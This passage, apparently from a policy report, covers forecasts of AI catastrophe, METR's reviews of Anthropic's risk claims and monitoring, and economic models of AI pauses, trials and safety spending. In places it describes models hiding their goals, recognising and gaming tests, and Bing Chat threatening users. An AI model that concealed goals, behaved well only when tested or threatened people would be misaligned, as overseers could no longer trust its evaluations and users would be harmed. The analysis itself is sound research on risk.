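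| Question | Origin | Average share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Popular sites | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test | Popular sites | 0.27% |

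Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For answers due between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was eleven, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds. People who write questions for public sites are usually interested in the events themselves rather than in what they would show about extinction, so their questions were a weak baseline for judging the interviews. The same eight superforecasters also helped choose the shortlist, which favoured questions they had already found informative. With so few people, one strong opinion can dominate an average, and every question had at least one respondent who expected to learn little or nothing from it. Eleven experts also rated the questions, but only four to six of them responded to each one.

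Answering even the best question would leave about 94 per cent of the uncertainty. Answering several should remove more, though probably less than the sum of their scores, because many of these events would tend to happen together. The top two questions are also about whether AI has already done serious harm, so waiting for the most informative evidence on the list means waiting for people to die or lose basic freedoms.

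### Predictions that have already come due

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that most of the questions from 2023 are due to be answered in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the forecasters then to see whether they change their minds as they said they would.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a set of famous mathematical problems. The concerned group's median forecast was 10 per cent and the sceptics' was 20 per cent. The set included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and in November 2026 mathematicians proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with AI. The question therefore seems to have been answered early, though a panel must formally decide whether AI supplied the key pieces.

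Both groups indicated that AI solving such a problem should hardly affect their views on risk. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 per cent if AI solved one and about 24 per cent if it didn't. For the median sceptic, the figures were 0.12 and 0.10 per cent respectively. A major advance in ability can be very weak evidence about catastrophe for people who already expected AI to become very capable, as both groups did. They gave AI about a 90 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

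More results are available from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI made, compared with 24.6 per cent from experts. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

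That is not a strong reason to trust the experts more about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. People who did well on short-term questions were as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly. Three years of results therefore did little to show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described the underlying problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*: forecasters learn slowly how accurate they are, and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

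### What evaluators can measure now

By late 2026 METR was examining the kind of evidence the 2023 participants had wanted. In October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

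The review's findings are useful for a particular date but less useful for predicting the next year, because reassurance based on models' limited ability weakens as that ability grows. Models also increasingly identify situations as possible tests, which weakens the results.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders could not have worked this out from published test scores alone. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

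Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. If that is correct, publishing the evidence would have made the problem worse, so Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information does no harm, would not apply. But the redaction means that other researchers have to rely on METR's judgement, because they can't check the most important reasoning for mistakes.

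Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive can change quickly even while beliefs about catastrophe barely change. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

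A revision like that changes which studies are worth starting. A two-year project that began in November 2026 would finish shortly before 2029, but well after the end of 2027. The new forecast may be wrong, and a group that has changed its forecast so much once may change it back. Still, a funder who gives the new forecast even a modest probability has a reason to prefer studies that produce partial results within months.

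### Choosing which experiment to run

Quantitative risk modelling can help a funder choose which studies to support. Analysts break a danger into steps, put a number or a range on each, and combine them to estimate the harm. They then work out which of the uncertain numbers could change the decision.

Suppose either 75 or 125 people a year will try to sabotage a local water supply. Without AI, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each successful attempt causes £20 million of damage. A new AI model would multiply the chance of success by either 1.5 or 3. A safeguard that removed this extra help would cost £15 million a year. If all the possibilities are equally likely and independent, the model adds an expected £25 million of damage a year, so the developer should pay for the safeguard unless it learns something new.

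| Unknown | Extra damage at the lower value | Extra damage at the higher value | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | £18.75 million | £31.25 million | Nothing |
| How much AI helps them | £10 million | £40 million | £2.5 million a year |

Counting the attackers would not change the decision, since the safeguard is worth its price either way. Measuring how much AI helps them could change it, because there is an even chance that the multiplier is only 1.5, in which case the developer would save £5 million a year by leaving the safeguard out. The experiment to run would therefore give novices a harmless version of the task, let a randomly chosen half use the model, and compare how well the two halves do.

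The same arithmetic is much less reliable for an AI catastrophe. Nobody has data for several of the steps, so analysts have to rely on experts, who may disagree as widely as the two groups did in 2023. A model can also leave out the way the harm actually happens, and measuring the other steps could then lead to negative learning. But as with robust decision making, a funder can still see which experiments would matter under most assumptions, even without believing the total.

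### What may stay unknown until too late

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement over AI risk to four main questions. Research can soon provide some evidence on each, but the most divisive part of a question often depends on AI systems nobody has built yet.

| Source of disagreement | What research could show within months | What may stay unknown until the danger arrives |
|---|---|---|
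| How long until AI far surpasses people in every relevant field | How fast models are improving, and how much AI speeds up the work | Whether progress continues at that pace |
| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | How existing models behave in experiments | Whether more capable models hide their goals |
| Whether killing everyone would remain difficult | How well defences work against known weapons | What weapons a more capable AI could invent |
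| How well society would respond | How companies and governments handle small incidents | How they would handle a very large one |

The first question may be the easiest to make progress on, because companies already hold much of the evidence. The groups also disagree on it more than their agreement about powerful AI by 2100 would suggest. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being within the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Evidence that AI was developing much faster than the sceptics expected could therefore matter more to them than another argument about whether it was dangerous in principle.

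Questions about hidden goals are harder to settle. Researchers can train a model to conceal a goal and see whether testers find it. This experiment takes months and would help show how often tests miss a real danger. But it can't show whether a much more capable model would conceal its goals in the same way, and the first clear evidence that it does could be harm it has caused.

Some decisions don't depend on settling any of this. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone alive. It would prevent roughly a million deaths on average at the sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent, and about 160 million at the concerned group's 20 per cent. Either figure would justify spending a great deal on such a measure. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The difference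 between the groups matters more for a measure with enormous drawbacks, such as halting AI development for decades, which could delay medical advances that would save millions of lives.

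## What do economic models say about learning while AI advances?

People who want to halt AI development often say that a halt would give researchers time to learn how dangerous AI is. Researchers would learn during a halt if evidence arrives with time alone (learning by waiting), but a halt would stop the learning if evidence arrives only as people build or use the technology (learning by doing).

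Suppose a company has made an AI tutor for schools. The tutor has a 0.75 probability of being harmless and worth 10 units a year. Otherwise it damages children's education, for a net loss of 40 units a year. The government decides what to allow this year, and decides again next year with whatever it has learned. The government can withdraw the tutor at no cost.

| Choice in the first year | Two-year value if time reveals the truth | Two-year value if only use reveals it |
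|---|---|---|
| Ban the tutor | 7.5 | 0 |
| Allow it in every school | 5 | 5 |
| Allow it in a tenth of schools | 7.25 | 7.25 |

If time reveals the truth, the government should ban the tutor for a year and then allow it only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If only use reveals the truth, the government learns nothing from a year's ban. Using the tutor loses 2.5 a year on average, so the government would never allow it and would never find out whether it is safe, though it probably is. The trial does well in both cases, as long as a tenth of schools is enough to reveal the harm.

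Reversibility also matters. If schools could never stop using the tutor, allowing it everywhere would be worth −5. The trial would still be worth 6.25, because only a tenth of schools would be stuck with the tutor if it proved harmful.

### When time teaches and when use does

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but might cause a disaster. They assume society learns about that danger at the same rate however much it uses the technology, so using it less reduces output but doesn't slow learning. A sector should adopt the technology only if the damage it could do there is below a threshold. In the online appendix, that threshold depends on how likely society thinks the danger is and how productive the technology has become. As years pass without a disaster, the danger looks less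 likely and more sectors should adopt the technology.

The best path for adoption is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Firms adopt too fast because they don't pay for all the harm they might cause. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough, since some sectors could do far more damage than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the tentative recommendation as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on particular sectors.

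Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets nearly the opposite result. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI, society generally does better by adopting it faster, because it can then discover and respond to the harms sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse adoption. Gans's policy advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is more cautious. He recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. In the tutor example, a trial reveals as much about harms as full release and exposes a tenth as many children.

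In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) work out how such experiments should be regulated. They first recommended compulsory testing combined with legal liability for harm. By the May 2026 version, they had replaced this with a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either approves the product for everyone or withdraws it.

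The 2026 model has one developer, two periods and a harm that grows with the number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how bad the harm is. When the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the best number of trial users is

κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

Here N is the population, κ is the number of users that would make an answer certain, and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly a larger trial becomes more informative. Λ is the future gain per person from being able to act on the answer, divided by the expected loss from each trial user now. With a population of 1 million, κ = 10,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 users and a 50 per cent chance of producing an answer. A developer that estimates Λ at 0.015 will want 5,625 users. Developers overestimate Λ in this model because they ignore most of the harm to other people and are more optimistic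 about how large that harm will be.

That optimism is also why direct approval works better than taxes in the model. A tax equal to the actual damage would work if everyone agreed about the risk, but a developer who expects little damage also expects to pay little tax. A tax based on expected damage would have to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate.

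Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 release of its Claude Mythos model, which went only to selected organisations, as an example of a limited trial. But they judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so their rule is ideal only if the regulator is right about the risk. They also assume that the second decision can undo the first. If release is irreversible, the second period has no weight in their model, and a trial has no value as a source of information. A small trial is also a poor safeguard against a system that could do catastrophic harm in the hands of one user, or inside the company that built it.

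Each assumption about learning is sometimes right for AI. If companies stopped training stronger models, researchers could still study the goals and abilities of existing ones, but they could not test the stronger models. A ban on releasing models would prevent researchers from seeing harms that appear only when millions of people use them, such as the effects on children who grow up with an AI tutor.

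### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of learning in one model. A graph of the model has time on the horizontal axis and the level of the technology, meaning how far a company has developed or deployed it, on the vertical axis. As time passes, the company can stay at its current level or move up, but it can't move down.

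Every point on the graph comes with a certain amount of knowledge. A thousand people using a system for five years might reveal different things from a million people using it for a month, and nobody can say in general which is more informative. A million people using it for five years would reveal at least as much as both combined, and perhaps more, because some side effects appear only with wide use over a long time. New evidence can also change how we interpret earlier evidence.

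The company may know more than the regulator, and it wants to expand more than society would like because it gains more from success or loses less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should use an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the level of the technology at each date that changes as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this year and five million next year, but keep the cap at a million if serious harm appears. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap.

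The paper's first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Across every way a company might learn and every degree of excess keenness it might have, society's lowest average outcome is at least as high under this rule as under any other.

No rule can guarantee society a better result than the regulator would get by choosing the path herself, because the company might know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit follows the path she would choose, so society gets that result if the company always goes as fast as it may. If the company goes slower, society does at least as well, because a company that is too keen to expand holds back only when its information means society should hold back too.

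"Worst case" here refers to the company, not the technology. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of untrustworthy probabilities. Even the best achievable guarantee could leave a high chance of disaster.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, she has no reason to replace it with another that would do at least as well with every possible company and better with some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee when the technology has a finite number of levels.

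For example, a rule with the same cap that also rewarded companies for reaching it might offer the same worst-case guarantee. But a company that privately learned bad news might keep expanding to collect the reward, so the regulator would later want to abolish the reward. Companies that foresaw this would not trust the rule.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a lot without causing significant harm. That is evidence for learning by doing, although one good outcome doesn't show that it was wise to take the risk.

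In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time as people develop protections. Delay then both reveals the danger and gives people time to reduce it.

### Whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay

How much a delay improves safety depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive that research is. One promise is a risk ceiling, which caps the risk of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI) in any month. The other is a deadline, which caps how many months late each advance in AI may arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake.

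The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A company divides its computing power between customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly danger is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The function h is the danger from having such a model at all, and k is the danger from each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger.

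In Gan's main scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. The deadline gives it 30 months, 12 more than the 18 that development takes at full speed. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

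That calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI, so a workable plan needs safety research to be somewhat more productive. Gan's plan is "learn-then-replay". For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and stops making AI more capable. It then follows its original full-speed development schedule, exactly a year late. Computing power quadruples during the year, so this development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety.

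This plan fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two years, because they get no services until development is finished. The table compares this plan with cheaper versions.

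| Plan | Productivity needed to keep the ceiling | Catastrophe risk at the assumed productivity of 1 | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Well above 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then spend all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then spend 40% on safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then spend the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

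The ceiling alone would allow a total risk of 77 per cent if the danger stayed at that level for all 30 months. Learn-then-replay's total risk is much lower only because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

The numbers, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of allowable delay, come mainly from the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgments, that a system of independent safety assessments would reduce the risk to about 40 per cent. He treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the same reduction, a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Other forecasters put the overall risk far below 75 per cent, and a different estimate of how much assessments would reduce the risk would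 change the productivity figure.

Most of the "safety research" in this model makes AI less dangerous, so in that sense it is direct mitigation, and the 8 per cent is not a result about studying AI risk first. The risk research would be measuring how productive the safety work is. Judging by Gan's figures, this could be valuable. A regulator who must allow for a productivity of 0.69 needs the plan that costs 13 per cent of services, while one who can rule out anything below 1 can keep the same promises for 4.1 per cent. Not all of this difference is a gain, because at a productivity of 1 the cheaper plan leaves a risk of 8 per cent instead of 2.

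If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would increase the risk, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. Gan considers a rule that reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety, which slows development by a year. Under that assumption, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

### When safety research is better done later

Learning first isn't always best. Researchers may get more done with stronger models, and what they learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan compares two pauses of the same length, one starting at t₁ and the other at a later date t₂, with the same share of computing power for safety and the same development afterwards. The later pause leaves less total danger if and only if

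∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u)[e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u)[1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁

Here λ(u) is the danger at time u without the extra pause, and T is when development ends. The terms z₁(u) and z₂(u) are the extra safety knowledge from each pause that is still useful at time u, and E₁ and E₂ are the danger the world faces during each pause. The left side is the extra protection that the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection lost by not pausing earlier, plus any extra danger from pausing once a stronger model exists.

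Gan applied this to a 12-month pause in which the company moves computing power from development to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge from the first models still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
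| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then the benefit is about 3 points. A late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling, so a regulator who has promised a ceiling must first check which starting dates would keep it. With the original ceiling, no starting date works for the technology in the last row, because an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months and the deadline allows 12.

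### How much mitigation is worth paying for

Gan reports danger and lost services separately, without deciding how much service is worth giving up to reduce the danger. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes that comparison using the value of a statistical life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

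Let s be the share of national income that society spends on mitigation. At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the best share is about 1.8 per cent. In the full model's central case, where half the risk is avoidable, it is 15.8 per cent a year for ten years.

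Since nobody knows the risk or how well mitigation works, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for both. The extinction risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share that spending could remove ranged from none to all. A second set of simulations gave some weight to future generations, and a third allowed for a higher risk.

| | Existing people only, risk up to 2% | Some weight on future generations | Existing people only, risk up to 10% |
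|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of income | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing is best in a third of the first set because it isn't worth paying to reduce a small risk when mitigation is ineffective. In the central case, the best share to spend would fall from 15.8 per cent to zero if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Studying whether mitigation works might therefore be as useful to a funder as estimating the risk more accurately.

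The 8.1 per cent figure is an average over 10 million simulations, in each of which society knows the true values and chooses the best spending for them. A real government has to choose before it knows the values, and its best single choice may differ from that average. Jones doesn't calculate that choice, or how much it would be worth to learn the values first.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari notes that Jones's model also leaves out learning over time and the possibility that people distrust all the available probabilities. He questions whether governments can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety measures affect both. He adds that the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of its income on limiting climate change. This comparison gives an idea of the size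 of the programme Jones proposes, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

### When to launch superintelligence

Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, considering only the interests of those alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

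In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. This compares launching now only with never launching, and a delay can be better than either if safety work would reduce the risk. In his timing model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

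He then divides the wait into the periods before and after there is an AI capable enough to become superintelligence. Researchers can study only weaker systems until the second period, when they can study the actual system. He assumes they would then make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year before slowing down. Under many assumptions, it is best to reach the second period quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

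Gan's main scenario favours an early pause, and much of the difference from Bostrom's analysis comes from their assumptions about research. Bostrom assumes that research becomes far more productive once the real system exists, while Gan's main scenario holds productivity constant and assumes that early knowledge keeps its full value. Evidence about how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next would help decide between these assumptions, and researchers can collect some of it now.

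Bostrom also separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. In one version of the model, the system's initial chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average estimate is 50 per cent before any test or improvement, and a single pass would lower it to about 20 per cent. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, so the launch date isn't fixed.

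The focus on people alive today matters a great deal, because Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also cares about all future generations, if they reduce the risk of extinction. In a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection has some basis, because the paper supports speeding up the approach to superintelligence in many scenarios, though it also supports a pause near the end.

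### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a race in which each company or country chooses its speed in response to the others. Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer, Koh and Sanguanmoo model one company, and Gan represents the rival by a fixed deadline. Gan leaves the race to a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The omission matters because a company that pauses may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and the danger may then arrive without the additional safety the pause was meant to provide.

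The models also leave out AI systems that recognise tests and behave well in them. If a system can do this, passing a series of tests should lower the estimate of risk by much less than Bostrom's calculation implies, and a speed limit that rises after each pass could rise too fast.

Enforcement is the other large gap. A risk ceiling requires measuring the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Learn-then-replay requires inspectors to confirm that a company is using its computing power for safety. Gan notes that inspectors could more easily detect how much computing power a company has than distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable.

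## Should AI regulation wait for more evidence?

Regulators can limit the spread of a technology or require a trial only if a legislature has given them the power, and many legislators want better evidence about AI before granting it. Researchers disagree mainly about which rules need strong evidence first. Few on either side think governments should simply wait.

### The case against regulating on guesses

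In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the best case for holding back restrictive rules. They describe two sound ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count similar past events, such as car accidents, and poker players calculate from an exact model of the game. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so the published estimates are personal judgements. The effects of restricting AI are also uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor think some restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely.

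Their other argument is about legitimacy. They believe a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law that requires a licence to develop AI therefore needs a stronger justification than a programme that pays for defences against it.

The argument about probabilities is weaker than it seems, because a government that permits everything until somebody produces a well-founded probability is also acting on a guess that the danger is small. The Colorado River planners had no agreed probabilities either, but they could still work out when each plan would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their view of AI is mistaken. The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer, but it doesn't rule out all precaution. Governments keep new medicines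 off the market until the manufacturer has tested them, and few people regard that as an abuse of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy. They suggest that governments should:

- fund research on how criminals and others actually use AI, a subject that gets less attention than what models are capable of
- support reviews that bring evidence together, and more adversarial collaborations
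- monitor how people use AI and how it fails, by law if necessary
- tell researchers which kinds of evidence would help with a decision
- consider how any AI policy would affect the supply of evidence.

The last suggestion can support either side of an argument. For example, publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it, while keeping the model on a company's own computers makes it easier to see how people use it.

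While the evidence comes in, they want governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They call most of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. But they also favour open release of models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise caution and a readiness to change course, but a government can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

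### Resilience or extraordinary powers

The journalist Derek Thompson found *AI as Normal Technology* convincing about jobs but not about safety. AI models develop abilities that surprise even their developers, he argued, and this justifies extraordinary action, such as preventing companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more of these things it does:

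- restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated
- burdens the companies that make a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it
- bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency declaration.

Such interventions can be very burdensome. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, they argue, governments should concentrate on being ready when the delay ends. They also note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation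 of a programmer who had released some. The government later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is most convincing about misuse by outsiders. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can stop a would-be poisoner by screening orders, whether or not he had help from AI. The reply is less convincing about accidents inside an AI company, because the company that would be restricted is also the one responsible for the harm. Gaining a few months can also be valuable if software firms use the time to fix flaws before attackers find them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run.

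They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislators, agencies and private bodies to work together for years, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Their preferred policy is therefore a less dependable alternative to restrictions, since a country could reject restrictions and then fail to build resilience.

### Who produces the evidence

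In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because researchers are much more likely to find evidence of some harms than of others.

Evidence of AI risk is incomplete, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still show subtler prejudice in its choice of words. Harms without precedent leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made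 engineers less attentive to warnings. AI researchers also come mostly from a few countries, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India.

Money may affect the evidence too. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI academics had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. The figure was 97 per cent among academics working on ethics.

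Some of these biases could make AI look more dangerous than it is. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, and Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that company leaders exaggerate the risks so that regulators will rely on their expertise. Bias is a reason to put less trust in a finding that AI is safe, as with the fallible study in the two-world example, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

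### Manufactured doubt

An industry facing regulation can delay it by creating or exaggerating uncertainty, a tactic known as manufactured doubt. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking, and fossil-fuel companies later did much the same for climate change.

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of several quotations are about AI. In 1965, a cancer doctor told a congressional hearing on tobacco that Congress should "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay." In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time." Members of Congress made much the same argument in a 2024 letter opposing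 an AI safety bill.

They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan. The article did not disclose that five of its authors, one of them a vice-president of Meta, had ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note added later says only that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

The resemblance to tobacco is a good reason to ask who wants the delay, but it can't show that delay is wrong. Anyone who had demanded more evidence before the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 would have been right. A better test is whether people who ask for evidence also support collecting it and can say what finding would change their minds. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, similarly proposed that anyone sincere about evidence-based regulation should name the findings that would trigger it. It also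 pointed out that the most convincing evidence of a catastrophe would come only when the catastrophe happened.

Bommasani's group does fairly well on this test. It asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies and called for a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses. Casper and colleagues found the group's proposals easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could tell when governments had carried them out.

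### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

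They propose 15 goals for evidence-seeking policies, meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce information:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate models.
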